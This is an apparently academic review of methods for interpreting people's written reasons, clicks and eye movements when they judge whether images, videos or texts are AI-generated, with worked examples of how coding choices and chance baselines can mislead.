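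The most useful of Dibia's codes is for unsupported assertions, in which a reviewer says that AI wrote the book but gives no evidence. Seven of the 36 reviews were of this type. Without this code, a coder would have to assign a reason to a review that gives none. But the two models did not always apply it to the same reviews. One coded "AI Generated trash" as an unsupported assertion, and the other coded it as a complaint about poor writing. Two of the six disagreements were of this kind, which is a lot for a category of seven reviews.

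The models also coded the whole review, including the parts that didn't mention AI, which would be a weakness even if they had agreed perfectly. If a reviewer complains that a book is shallow and adds at the end that a chatbot probably wrote it, the models can code "shallow content" as the reason for the suspicion. The reviewer may have meant that, or may have been making two separate complaints.

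In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) coded written reasons with a program instead of human readers. They reanalysed a quiz on the blog Astral Codex Ten in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were by humans or AI. Six of the pictures had a field for an explanation, and people filled in these fields 49,268 times. The researchers wrote keyword lists for six kinds of reason, printed them in an appendix and had the program search for matches. For example, "gorgeous" and "soul" count as artistic merit, and "fingers" and "glitch" as technical cues. If a word such as "no" or "lacks" appears within the three words before a merit word, the program counts it as a lack of merit. The program also deletes phrases such as "on the other hand" before it searches for mentions of hands.

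A word list applies the same rules to every explanation, and anyone can run it again. Its codes don't depend on whether the item was actually made by AI or on what the person judged it to be. But it can't account for how words are used in an argument. One person called a picture human because it had small details "that are not artefacts", and the program recorded a technical cue. Another judged a poem human because "AI has no emotions", and the program recorded that the poem lacked merit.

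Chen and colleagues give these examples themselves. They say that they haven't compared the list with human coding, and they warn that its errors may be related to the verdict. This seems likely, because people who answer "human" often explain what AI would have got wrong, so their explanations contain words for faults even though they found none.

The lists also miss most of what people wrote. Each of the six categories matched between 1.4% and 13.9% of the picture explanations. These percentages add up to 26%, and some explanations matched more than one category, so about three-quarters or more matched none. For example, the comment "the window has no frame" names a specific fault but contains none of the keywords. The percentages measure how often people used certain words and are poor estimates of how often they gave a certain kind of reason.

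### Do models code as people would?

Two models can agree because both interpret a review correctly or because both have learned to make the same mistakes. Only a comparison with human coders can show which. Dibia made this comparison for the 1-to-10 scores but not for the codes. An author scored 50 reviews without seeing the model's scores. The table compares agreement between models with agreement between model and human, using the intraclass correlation, a measure for numerical scores on which 1 is perfect agreement.

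| What the score measures | Two models | Model and human |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion that AI wrote the book | 0.969 | 0.924 |
| Complaints about shallow content | 0.870 | 0.799 |
| Complaints about factual errors | 0.915 | 0.621 |
| Complaints about marketing, delivery or formatting | 0.846 | 0.597 |
| Complaints about writing and presentation | 0.874 | 0.526 |

The two columns come from different samples, so small differences mean little. But for the last three rows, the models agreed with each other far more than the main model agreed with the human. Dibia points out that finding a stated suspicion is extraction, while rating a complaint's severity requires judgement. Several reason codes, such as "poor writing quality", require the same kind of judgement as the bottom row. The kappa of 0.801 between two models may therefore overstate how well either would match a person.

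The human codes are an imperfect standard too, because they came from a single scorer, and two people might have disagreed just as much. Dibia cites a study by Shaib and colleagues in which professional copy-editors judged whether texts were "slop". Kappa ranged from −0.15 to 0.29 between the editors and was 0.01 for GPT-5. If trained people can't agree on a category, a model can't match them, and the codebook needs revising before anyone applies it.

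High agreement can also include shared mistakes. The model flagged 38 reviews for suspicion of AI, and the human scorer agreed on 37. But two of the 38 made no such claim, so the human and the model must both have been wrong about at least one. In one of the two, written in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the reviewer speculated that the author hadn't personally written the book.

Small error rates can badly distort the count of a rare code. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reasons mention reflections, and a model finds 18 of these but wrongly adds 30 of the other 980. It agrees with a perfect human coder on 96.8% of the reasons, but it reports 48 mentions instead of 20. If those 30 errors come mostly from reasons for "AI" verdicts, the model will also create a false link between reflections and suspicion. A small sample for people to check should therefore include many reasons that the model put in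 rare categories and some that it left out of them.

Kamali and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to code intelligence analysts' comments, and they likewise warn that a model may be systematically biased compared with expert coders. The model sorted comments as short as "hair" and "fingers" into the five categories of fault taught in the analysts' course. "Fingers" will go under anatomy, even if the analyst meant that the skin on the fingers looked like plastic. A human coder with only the text would have the same problem.

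### Verdicts without reasons

Coders can only work with what people wrote, and most studies let people leave the reason blank. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people wrote a reason in 57.9% of trials, which leaves 1,146 verdicts without one. The analysis also leaves out the 69 of 205 participants who didn't finish the experiment. The response rate was higher in the study by Chen and colleagues, where 11,123 people gave six answers each and explained about three-quarters of the 66,738 total.

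The gap is wider for Högemann and colleagues. Based on their accuracy figures, participants correctly identified AI-generated pictures about 1,770 times, but they left only 511 comments. If all the comments came with correct verdicts, about 71% of the correct verdicts have no written reason, and the 48 comments about a vague feeling account for just under 3%. But people with only a vague feeling may well leave an optional field blank. If everyone who wrote nothing had gone by feeling alone, the share would be 74%. The true share is surely somewhere in between, and the comments can't narrow it down.

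Missing reasons can also distort comparisons between items. FLUX.1-dev pictures drew only 35 comments, while the other four generators averaged 119 each. People called the FLUX.1-dev pictures AI much less often, so they had fewer suspicions to explain, and the low count does not necessarily mean that they saw little to criticise. For every 100 correct verdicts, people left about 23 comments on FLUX.1-dev pictures and 29 on the others, a much smaller difference.

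Before-and-after comparisons have a similar problem. In the study by Kamali and colleagues, 24 analysts wrote 250 comments before a course, and only 11 of them wrote the 115 comments collected after it. The share of comments about violations of physics, such as impossible shadows, fell from 20% to 7%. This was the only one of the five categories whose before and after confidence intervals didn't overlap. The analysts may have changed what they looked for, or those who liked to write about shadows may have stopped commenting. Kamali and colleagues say that the 11 analysts' own comments generally followed the overall shift towards functional and stylistic faults. This is some evidence for the first explanation, but they describe it as exploratory. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they were calculated as if each comment came from a different person.

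Other answers are missing by design. For example, Kamali and colleagues asked only about "AI" verdicts. Högemann and colleagues set aside the comments on real photographs, so their published categories contain none of the reasons participants gave for wrongly calling a real photograph AI. Participants made this mistake about 1,060 times, which is 37% of all their "AI" verdicts.

Researchers can ask about both answers, as Tan and colleagues did. Lazik and colleagues asked their 54 participants why they had judged each profile to be human-made or AI-generated, or why they were undecided. Where writing is optional, researchers can at least report how often people wrote a reason, broken down by verdict, accuracy and confidence. In Tan and colleagues' study, researchers could also check whether people who wrote nothing picked the tag "Intuitive, hard to explain" more often than those who wrote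 a reason.

### "It just feels off"

Many people who give a written reason say that they can't explain their verdict. One participant in Högemann and colleagues' study wrote, "The whole style reminds me of AI. I cannot explain it exactly". Codebooks treat such answers differently. Högemann and colleagues have a category for intuition, as do Tan and colleagues. Dibia coded much the same answer, "Feels like it was written by AI", as an unsupported assertion, which records a lack of evidence instead of a feeling. The word list that Chen and colleagues used has no category for intuition, so "it just feels off" can't be told apart from other unmatched explanations.

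The share of intuitive answers varies widely between studies. It was about 9% of the comments analysed by Högemann and colleagues and roughly one in five of the human reasons in the study by Tan and colleagues. When Moeßner and Adel asked about this directly, people attributed about half of their decisions to a general impression. The studies used different people and pictures, but how the researchers asked probably explains part of the difference. A text field encourages people to name something, and those with nothing to name can skip it.

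If researchers dropped vague answers because they don't describe the image, readers would conclude that people judge images more analytically than they reported doing. Suppose that, of 100 people explaining a verdict, 40 mention texture, 30 mention lighting and 30 say that it felt wrong. Without the last group, the results are 57% texture and 43% lighting, and every participant seems to have reached a verdict by inspecting details. The same thing happens less visibly when vague answers go into "other", or when a coder files "the skin feels wrong somehow" under skin.

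Researchers should keep these answers in the total and divide them more finely. "It feels off" expresses a feeling, "it's obviously AI" is a confident claim without evidence, and "no idea, I guessed" is a guess. "It feels off, maybe the eyes" contains a feeling and a cue, so it should get a code for each. Researchers can then report how many verdicts came with a cue, how many with a reason but no cue, and how many with no reason.

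Coding a reason as intuition means only that the participant named no cue. Mismatched earrings in a portrait, for example, may have caused the feeling without the participant consciously noticing them. Coders could not record such a cue from the written reason, whatever codebook they used.

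## What does a click on an image show?

Researchers have to interpret written reasons before they can count them, but a click is already a pair of coordinates, so they can add clicks up without a codebook. They still have to decide how large an area each click represents and what to compare the total with, and both choices affect the result.

### From clicks to a map

Poletti and colleagues, whose participants marked one or two suspicious points per image, used 52 images from DALL-E 2, SDXL 1.0, Midjourney and Flux.1. They made a click map for each image in four steps:

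1. Start with a value of zero at every pixel.
2. Draw a disc around each click and add the same amount to every pixel inside it, so that overlapping discs add up.
3. Rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1.
4. Sharpen the map with exponential scaling, so that the most popular spots stand out more.

The discs allow for imprecise clicking. Two people marking the same deformed thumb will rarely click the same pixel, but their discs will overlap. In the main results, the radius is 8.8% of the image size, so one disc covers about 2.4% of a square image. A disc that size can cover the whole head in a full-length photograph of a person.

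Sharpening makes participants look more unanimous than they were. If it cubed each value, for example, a spot with half as many clicks as the most popular one would drop from 0.5 to 0.125. Poletti and colleagues chose the radius and the degree of sharpening to avoid favouring any particular method of explaining a detector. That suits their aim of comparing people with detectors, but these settings don't measure how precisely people click.

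### Comparing two maps

Software can produce a map of the parts of an image that mattered most to a detector's output. Poletti and colleagues applied 16 methods of doing this to four detectors, and compared the results with the click maps using cosine similarity:

S(H, M) = Σ HᵢMᵢ / (√Σ Hᵢ² × √Σ Mᵢ²)

Hᵢ and Mᵢ are the values of the click map and the detector map at pixel *i*. The similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

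The researchers also sorted the written explanations into 12 categories and made a click map for each. The best average similarity for a category ranged from 0.18 (unnaturally blurred backgrounds) to 0.43 (well-known people behaving oddly). It was higher when they pooled the categories, at 0.47 for all explanations about visual quality and 0.46 for all explanations about the realism of the content.

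Poletti and colleagues suggest that detectors combine many low-level features rather than isolating the single concepts that people name. Whether or not they are right, splitting the clicks by category would lower the similarity. Suppose a detector map and a click map evenly cover the same 30 squares of a 100-square grid, so their similarity is 1. If the clicks are then split into three categories, each covering a different 10 of those squares, each category's map has a similarity of only 10 / √(10 × 30) ≈ 0.58, even though every click is still in an area the detector used. The researchers could check for this effect by splitting the clicks into random groups of the same sizes.

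It is also hard to say whether 0.47 is high. Two maps that each cover a random half of the squares will share, on average, a quarter of all the squares, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Maps that cover less of the image score lower by chance. The published figures are the best scores from up to 64 combinations of method and detector, and selecting them this way pushes them up.

Moeßner and Adel compared their participants' choices on a 3-by-3 grid with the output of one detector. The correlations were about 0.20 for areas that suggested AI and 0.23 for areas that suggested a real photograph, and neither was statistically significant. But with only nine squares per image, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. It would be more informative to test whether the correlations for all 120 images tend to be above zero.

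### Searching for flaws in fake images

Poletti and colleagues showed only fake images and didn't ask people to judge whether they were real, so the clicks record a search for flaws. Someone who would have taken an image for a photograph still had to click somewhere. Without a comparison, we also can't tell how often people would have found equally suspicious places in real photographs.

Annotation projects have the same limitation, because the annotators know that the content is fake. For *GeneVA*, Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to mark faults in 16,356 AI-generated videos. After watching the whole video, the workers categorized and described each fault, and they could also draw a box around it. They could report at most five faults per video, because the researchers wanted the ones a typical viewer would notice.

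However, the workers also saw the text prompt for each video, which a typical viewer doesn't. For videos by the generator Sora, they reported an average of 1.48 faults when the video didn't match its prompt and 0.81 when it did. The mismatched videos may have been worse, but some of the extra faults may have been departures from the prompt.

For *ExDDV*, Hondru, Hogea and colleagues (2025) had two annotators click on faults in 4,369 deepfake videos, with the real video available beside each one for comparison. The annotators labelled a deepfake "hard" if they had to play it at least twice or consult the real video to find a fault. Readers can use this label to identify deepfakes whose faults an ordinary viewer might have missed.

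The annotators for *Skyra* always saw a real counterpart to the fake video, and had to find corresponding evidence in it for each fault they marked. This comparison helps rule out flaws caused by video compression. It makes the boxes better evidence of what the generator got wrong, but worse evidence of what people notice unaided. Even with the real video, annotators struggled to find precise faults in some of the best fakes, and their labels for poor fakes were often noisy.

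Li and colleagues tried to capture a more immediate impression. After two rounds of verdicts, three groups of 32 participants each saw six AI-generated images and had ten seconds per image to draw around the region they found most telling. One group saw the original images, another saw copies that had passed through social media, and the third saw copies that the researchers had made by methods such as printing and scanning.

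Ten seconds leaves little time to search an image exhaustively, so the task is closer to everyday viewing. But participants were asked to highlight "the area you focus on most", which may have had no effect on their verdict. All six images were again AI-generated, so the drawings can't show whether people would have marked similar regions in real photographs.

### How many clicks would land there by chance?

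Suppose researchers lay a ten-by-ten grid over a portrait, as Bray and colleagues did, and the face fills 60 of the 100 squares. Random clicks would land on the face 60% of the time, so out of 100 independent random clicks, usually between 50 and 70 would land there. If 66 of 100 participants' clicks landed on the face, that would not be enough to show that people judge portraits mainly by the face.

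A simple correction is to divide a region's share of the clicks by its share of the area. The face received 66% of the clicks and fills 60% of the image, so its ratio is 66 / 60 = 1.1. If the earrings received 12% of the clicks and fill 2% of the image, their ratio is 12 / 2 = 6. The earrings therefore attracted many more clicks for their size, although the face received far more in total.

The baseline also depends on what researchers count. If a face fills 60% of the frame and each participant clicks twice at random, the chance that at least one click hits the face is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. Poletti and colleagues report that participants selected a person in the image 69.7% of the time. If every response had two clicks, random clicking would produce the same rate in images where the person filled about 45% of the frame. When participants selected a person, face and hands made up 62.3% of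 the selected items. That would show a strong preference for face and hands in full-length photographs, but perhaps none in close-up portraits. The paper doesn't report how much of each image the person, face or hands filled.

Correcting for area is not enough, because people don't click at random even when nothing is wrong with an image. Faces attract attention, and so does the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. In the images used by Poletti and colleagues, participants clicked on the background less often when a person was present, and on the face more often when that person was famous. They may have compared a famous face with their memory of it, or they may have found it more interesting.

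Real photographs would provide a better baseline. If 66% of clicks land on the face in AI portraits and 65% in similar real ones, the clicks mostly show that people pay attention to faces. Researchers would have to ask people to click on suspicious places in both kinds of image without telling them which images are real.

Eye-tracking researchers have a standard way to correct for people's tendency to look at the centre. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a measure called shuffled AUC to test how well a map predicts where people look in a video. The score is how often the map gives a higher value to a place where people looked in that video than to a place where they looked in other videos. A map that just highlights the centre will score close to 0.5, which is chance, because people look at the centre of most videos.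 The same method would work for clicks.

Agreement between annotators needs a chance baseline too. Hondru and colleagues had both annotators mark the same 100 deepfakes and counted how many clicks matched within a given distance and time:

| Window | Match in place | Match in time | Match in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels, about 1 second | 79.6% | 54.7% | 35.1% |
| 75 pixels, about 2 seconds | 89.7% | 66.1% | 53.8% |
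| 100 pixels, about 4 seconds | 93.9% | 84.5% | 75.9% |

The researchers describe the agreement as significant, but they don't say how often clicks would match by chance. The faults in face-swapped videos are mostly on the face, and two random clicks on a face would often land close together. The videos also vary in size. Fifty pixels is 18% of the height of the smallest ones but less than 5% of either side of the largest, so the same window is much stricter for the largest videos.

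### What a click leaves out

Many judgements don't depend on one part of the image. When participants in Moeßner and Adel's study correctly recognised a real photograph, they attributed the decision to a general impression 71.45% of the time. Poletti and colleagues didn't offer that answer, so a participant who felt that a whole portrait was too smooth had to choose a point, and may well have chosen the face.

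A click also can't show a relation between two places. Someone who notices mismatched earrings can click on both, but another person might click on the same two spots because each earring looks deformed. Recording eye movements doesn't solve this. In *AI Images vs. Real Photographs*, Osińska, Kortas and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 36 people as they judged 24 images. The researchers say the recordings couldn't reveal mental strategies such as checking symmetry or comparing the focus of foreground and background.

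People sometimes judge an image to be AI-generated because something is missing from it. When explaining their verdicts after the session, some participants said they had taken a picture of a car for AI because it had no driver or no motion blur. A participant could click on the empty driver's seat, but a researcher might think the click marked a flaw in the seat itself. It is even less clear where to click for missing motion blur.

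Even a well-placed click on a cheek doesn't show whether the texture of the skin, its colour or the light falling on it mattered. Unless the question specifies which, the click also doesn't show whether the cheek made the image seem real or AI-generated. Osińska and colleagues list surface texture, brush marks and the artist's signature both as reasons for calling a painting real and as reasons for calling one AI.

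Written explanations can settle some of these questions, which is a good reason to collect them along with clicks. But researchers then have to code the explanations, which has its own problems.

### Where people look

An eye tracker uses a camera to record where people look. The usual unit is a fixation, a short period in which the eyes stay almost still. Unlike clicks, fixations are recorded before the verdict, and participants don't have to decide what to report. But the recording also includes places they checked and found unremarkable.

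People can look mostly at one part of an image and report relying on another. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces*, 20 people each judged 360 portraits. They looked mostly at the centre, where the face usually is, but "background" was their most common answer on the checklist of cues. Their checklist answers may have been wrong. Or a glance at a garbled background may have been enough for them to decide, while the face held their attention because it was a face. Total viewing time can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper also cites accuracy as evidence that backgrounds matter, but its text and table contradict each other on whether people did better with or without another person in the background.

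A written reason and a clicked region may agree because the region is eye-catching. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025) showed 255 engineering students a real and an AI-generated picture side by side and asked them to pick out the AI one as fast as possible. In the pair of car pictures that the paper shows, participants often looked at the front of the car, especially the logo. This fits the answers of 43 participants who said they had checked things like logos, text or number plates. But de Winter and colleagues point out that a logo may attract attention whatever strategy a viewer uses.

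Their results also show that habit can strongly affect gaze. Participants tended to look left first, whichever picture was there. When the AI picture was a futuristic design and the real one was ordinary, they looked at the AI picture first in 87.7% of trials if it was on the left, but in only 25.3% if it was on the right.

Researchers can separate a search for faults from ordinary viewing by changing the task. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to watch 20 videos and describe what happened, then to watch 20 others and judge whether each was AI-generated. In one AI video, a balloon bursts while a stick on the apparatus beside it turns into two. People describing the video mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for signs of AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the apparatus. The judging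 task always came second, though, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the differences.

*GazeVaLM* (2026) allows a closer comparison because the same people looked at the same images for two tasks. In one, sixteen radiologists made diagnoses from 60 chest X-rays, half of them synthetic, without knowing that any were. In the other, they classified each X-ray as real or synthetic. If a radiologist looks at a rib much longer when classifying than when diagnosing, the rib's eye-catching qualities can't fully explain the difference.

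Even a clear shift in gaze towards a fault doesn't prove that the fault affected the verdict. In another video used by Shi and colleagues, a tennis ball gradually changes from green to brown. People who recognised the video as AI-generated had looked more at the ball, and the researchers say this explains why the others missed the fault. This is plausible, since a subtle colour change is hard to notice out of the corner of the eye. But some people may have become suspicious for another reason and then looked at the ball to check. This is also just one video, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

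People can also look at a likely trouble spot and still accept the image. When participants in the study by Osińska and colleagues viewed one AI-generated face, men spent 15% of their viewing time on its ears, compared with 7% for women. The researchers suggest that the men looked there because AI often makes mistakes around the ears. If so, the check rarely helped, because only 22% of participants recognised the face as AI-generated. Across all the images, men were not significantly better than women at recognising AI.

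Deciding whether something is AI-generated also affects how people look at it. Shi and colleagues found that people made more fixations on AI videos they took for real than on those they recognised as AI, even though every video lasted five seconds. In the portrait study, AI faces that people recognised as AI also received the fewest fixations. People may stop searching once they find a fault, so a place they barely looked at could have decided the verdict.

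Some features of gaze are related to how people judge. In the experiments that used shuffled AUC, 90 people watched each video twice before judging it. Shi and colleagues used these people's eye movements to predict how realistic they found a video, with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for an automated measure of video quality. The most useful information was how consistently a person looked at the same places in both viewings. This consistency doesn't identify the cue behind a judgment, since someone who returns to the same spot may have found a fault there or may be watching the only thing that moves.

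Gaze may also reflect people's general approach. After the earlier experiment, the researchers sorted its 40 participants by how they described their strategy. The 25 who said they looked for specific anomalies, such as violations of physics, made more fixations and shorter eye movements than the 15 who said they went by a general feeling. This suggests that people's descriptions had some connection to how they watched, but not that any particular anomaly decided a verdict.

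### Clicking to reveal the image

Researchers can also have people click before they judge, so that each click controls what they see. In *Comparing Facial Expression Recognition in Humans and Machines*, Park and Wallraven (2021) removed the colour from 280 photographs of facial expressions and blurred them so heavily that the expressions were unrecognisable. Participants clicked to reveal small circles of the original, then chose between two expressions, such as happy and sad. They could click as often as they liked but were asked to use as few clicks as possible.

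The 22 participants in the analysis chose correctly 83.9% of the time. They usually uncovered the left eye first, then the right eye and the mouth. When a face was hard to classify, they often returned to the area around the left eye.

Unlike ordinary clicks and eye tracking, this lets researchers conclude that the mouth's fine details didn't influence a participant's answer if the participant never uncovered them. But a participant who did uncover the mouth may have learned nothing from it and decided by the eyes. To find out whether the mouth mattered, researchers would still have to cover or edit it and see whether the answers changed.

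The method would be harder to apply to AI-generated images. People know where to look for a smile, but they often don't know where a generator has made a mistake, so their first clicks would mainly show where they expect to find one. Blurring would also hide the overall look of the image and the texture of the skin, which may be what first makes people suspicious.

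## Do the reasons people give go with correct answers?

Researchers know which items AI made, so they can check whether people who stated a certain cue were right more often than usual. The usual measure is a subtraction:

accuracy when the cue is stated − accuracy over all verdicts

If people are right 80% of the time when they mention hair and 65% of the time overall, hair scores +15 percentage points. A high score doesn't prove that a cue is good, because the score also depends on which verdict people give when they mention the cue. Even a worthless cue can score very high or very low.

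### A worthless cue with a perfect record

Suppose a judge calls 70 of 100 AI images and 40 of 100 real images "AI". That makes 130 correct verdicts out of 200, or 65%. After half of the "AI" verdicts, picked by coin toss, the judge writes "too smooth". The words carry no information about the image, but their score varies widely:

| Verdicts included | Correct with "too smooth" | Correct in the comparison group | Difference |
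|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 35 of 55 (63.6%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | −1.4 points |
| On AI images | 35 of 35 (100%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | +30 points |
| On real images | 0 of 20 (0%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | −60 points |
| "AI" verdicts only | 35 of 55 (63.6%) | 35 of 55 without the words (63.6%) | 0 |

The judge writes "too smooth" only after answering "AI", so that comment always accompanies a correct answer when the image is AI-generated and a wrong answer when it is real. Any cue that people mention with only one verdict will show this reversal, whether or not it is a good sign of AI.

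Suppose instead that the judge has a good eye for smoothness, and writes the words after 45 of the 70 correct "AI" verdicts and only 10 of the 40 wrong ones. "AI" verdicts are then right 81.8% of the time with the words and 45.5% without them, a difference of 36 points. But the figures for AI images and real images are still +30 and −60. Only the comparison within a verdict distinguishes the observant judge from the one tossing a coin. Bray and colleagues' true-to-false ratios for single tells are comparisons within a verdict, because they cover only "AI" verdicts.

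The overall score also depends on the mix of images. If the coin-tossing judge sees 200 AI images and 100 real ones, 77.8% of "AI" verdicts are right, compared with 66.7% of all verdicts. The meaningless words then score +11 points only because "AI" is more often the right answer.

### 3,738 reasons from 19 models

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made all of these comparisons. In the study, 19 AI models that can interpret images each judged 198 portraits, of which 66 were real and 132 came from two image generators, and gave a one-sentence reason for each verdict. One of these models, GPT-5.4 mini, sorted all 3,738 reasons into 15 cues without being told which portraits were real. The reasons come from AI models rather than people, but the set is unusually complete because almost every verdict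 has one.

The models mentioned over-smoothness in 49.4% of their reasons and a natural or realistic look in 42.9%. Both cues reversed:

| Stated cue | All portraits | AI portraits | Real portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-smoothness | +13.2 points | +24.4 points | −77.6 points |
| Natural or realistic look | −14.4 points | −73.0 points | +17.1 points |

Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, so these figures imply that the models were right on between 73.0% and 75.6% of the AI portraits and between 77.6% and 82.9% of the real ones. When their explanations mentioned over-smoothness, they were therefore right on at least 97% of AI portraits and at most about 5% of real ones. This means that explanations mentioning over-smoothness almost always supported an "AI" verdict.

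The overall scores are also close to what meaningless words would get. Because two-thirds of the portraits were AI-generated, words that models attached at random to "AI" verdicts would score about +12 points, and words attached at random to "real" verdicts would score about −15. Kim and colleagues conclude that such cues indicate which verdict a model gave, not whether it was correct. Of the 15 cues, only hair had a positive score on both kinds of portrait, and its scores were small (+2.7 and +1.3).

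Among verdicts of the same kind, some cues went with correct answers. "AI" verdicts were right more often when the model's reasons included over-smoothness (by 12.2 percentage points) or an uncanny, too-perfect look (by 9.8 points). "Real" verdicts were right more often when the reasons included skin texture (by 25.9 points). The difference for a natural look was only 3.5 points, and its margin of error was about 13 points because only 62 "real" verdicts didn't mention it.

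Even these differences may partly reflect which model was judging. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait, so all its "real" verdicts were right. Llama 4 Maverick labeled nearly everything "real", and only about 38% of those verdicts were right. If Claude mentioned skin texture more often than Llama when it answered "real", skin texture would get a high score in the pooled data even if it made no difference within either model. Researchers could check this by analyzing each model separately, using the verdicts and cue codes that Kim and colleagues released.

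The same problem can arise with people. If careful participants are more accurate and also write about lighting more often, mentions of lighting will go with correct answers even if looking at the lighting never helped anyone. Comparing each participant's verdicts only with that same person's other verdicts would remove this effect, but this requires many written reasons from each person.

### The checklist from 1,667 people

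Kim and colleagues reanalysed public data on 1,667 adults from the earlier study by Kim and Kim. Each person had judged 20 portraits and then ticked the cues they had used. The researchers estimated how a person's accuracy varied with each cue ticked, holding constant their age, sex, device and other ticks.

Texture was the only one of the nine visual cues linked to higher accuracy. People who ticked it scored 3.8 percentage points higher, or about three-quarters of a portrait out of 20. A painting-like look was the most popular cue, at 68.6%, but had no reliable link with accuracy. People who ticked eyes or abnormal text did slightly worse. This could be because people who found the task hard checked more places, rather than because looking at the eyes misled them.

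Almost half of the participants (49.1%) ticked feeling or intuition, while the models' reasons contained practically no expressions of intuition or uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' description of these ticks as an admission of uncertainty is doubtful, because the checklist had separate options for "don't know" and "random guess", and a person can have a strong feeling that a face is fake.

Because of a technical fault, apparently involving a "select all" control on the form, 202 people were recorded as ticking every option except the free-text one. The accuracy analysis leaves these people out, but the percentages above include them. Without them, the share who ticked feeling or intuition falls to about 42%.

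The faulty records also affect the conclusions. In their original analysis of 1,330 smartphone users, Kim and Kim found that texture, a painting-like look and feeling all went with higher accuracy. No cue did so reliably among the 334 people on computers. In the reanalysis, the link between a painting-like look and accuracy is statistically significant only if the 202 faulty records are included. Among smartphone users, age, sex and people's ratings of their own confidence, exposure and attitude to AI explained about 35% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the three cues raised this by less than one percentage point.

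### A tick for 20 portraits and a reason for one

The models' and people's answers about eyes are not directly comparable because they count different things. The models mentioned eyes in 10.3% of their reasons, while 42.8% of people ticked eyes, which they could do if they had used them for just one of the 20 portraits. If each of a person's 20 reasons had a 10.3% chance of mentioning eyes, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of them did. By that standard, people may have used the eyes less than the models mentioned them. Kim and colleagues rightly call the comparison qualitative, although they also describe the models as under-citing eyes.

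The links between reasons and accuracy aren't comparable either. When judges give a reason for each portrait, a study can test whether they are right more often on the portraits where they mention texture. If each judge fills in a single checklist instead, the study can show only whether people who tick texture are better judges overall. Those people may do just as well on portraits where texture played no part, because they know more about image generators or have better eyesight.

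A checklist can't show verdict markers, because each tick covers both "AI" and "real" verdicts. The data would look the same even if everyone who ticked texture had used the word only to justify answering "AI".

### Creased receipts

Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues mistook about half of the real receipts for synthetic ones, citing ordinary flaws such as creases. One participant wrote that a receipt was "warped, not a clean rectangle".

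When people correctly accepted a real receipt, 52% of their written reasons included a short general phrase such as "looks like a real receipt". None of the 46 written reasons for wrongly rejecting one did. This difference is expected because such phrases restate the verdict, and hardly anyone would answer "synthetic" and then write that the receipt looks real.

Tan and colleagues describe only the reasons given for the real receipts, so we cannot tell whether creases were a misleading cue. We would also need to know how often people mentioned creases when they correctly answered "synthetic". By the published error rates, participants gave that answer for about 61 real receipts and 100 synthetic ones, so it was right about 62% of the time. If they mentioned creases equally often in both groups, "synthetic" answers that cited creases would also be right about 62% of the time. More frequent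 mentions for the real receipts would mean that citing creases was associated with mistakes.

Telling people to watch for odd text is unlikely to help. Participants often mentioned text and symbols when judging real receipts, so this advice would repeat what they already believe. Tan and colleagues instead recommend training people to tell ordinary flaws from signs of AI.

Their analysis of AI models has a similar gap. The two models that most often justified a "real" verdict with stock phrases, such as "no AI artifacts visible", were the least accurate. Tan and colleagues infer that the more a model relies on such phrases, the more often it is wrong. But none of the four models called a real photograph synthetic, so they differed in accuracy only because some accepted more fakes than others. We would learn more by comparing one model's "real" verdicts with and without stock phrases.

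### Expert readers and the word "crucial"

Some people identify AI-generated text very reliably, and their reasons are more promising evidence. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five people who often used language models for writing or editing. Each read 300 articles, half of them AI-generated, and wrote a paragraph explaining each verdict. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. Four other readers, who didn't use language models for writing, did little better than chance on the 60 articles they read.

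The researchers had GPT-4o code the experts' 1,500 explanations. Vocabulary came up in 53.1%, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8% and originality in 23.7%. The codes don't record whether an expert took a feature as a sign of AI or human writing, so the 53.1% combines reasons for opposite verdicts. One expert judged an article human because AI would not describe food as "chunky" or "musky", while another said an article's odd word choices suggested AI.

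Experts mentioned vocabulary more often when they were right to call an article AI than when they were wrong, which suggests that it was informative, though the comparison is rough. They mentioned it in 42.3% to 88% of explanations for correctly identified AI articles, across the sets of articles with published figures. When they wrongly called a human article AI, they mentioned it in 31% of explanations, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

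The evidence is thin, though, because the experts made few mistakes. Their individual scores imply about 42 false alarms, so 31% is only about 13 explanations. One expert, who paid particular attention to typical AI words, made 18 of the 42. About 94% of all the experts' "AI" verdicts were right, so stating any particular cue could not raise that figure much.

The less experienced readers also mentioned vocabulary, but they took any "fancy" or rare word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words language models overuse. If a codebook files both under "vocabulary", the score for that category will average a useful cue with a misleading one. The inexperienced readers also attributed neutral writing to AI, and wrongly believed that people make fewer grammatical errors than AI does.

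A cue's reliability can change quickly when the texts change. One expert identified at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only 16.7% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. The expert never mentioned formality in the second and third sets, but mentioned it in 66.7% of explanations for the o1-Pro articles. These articles used contractions and colloquial language, which the expert took as signs of a human writer. Russell and colleagues conclude that the expert relied too much on informality. The timing fits that conclusion well, but the o1-Pro articles also differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

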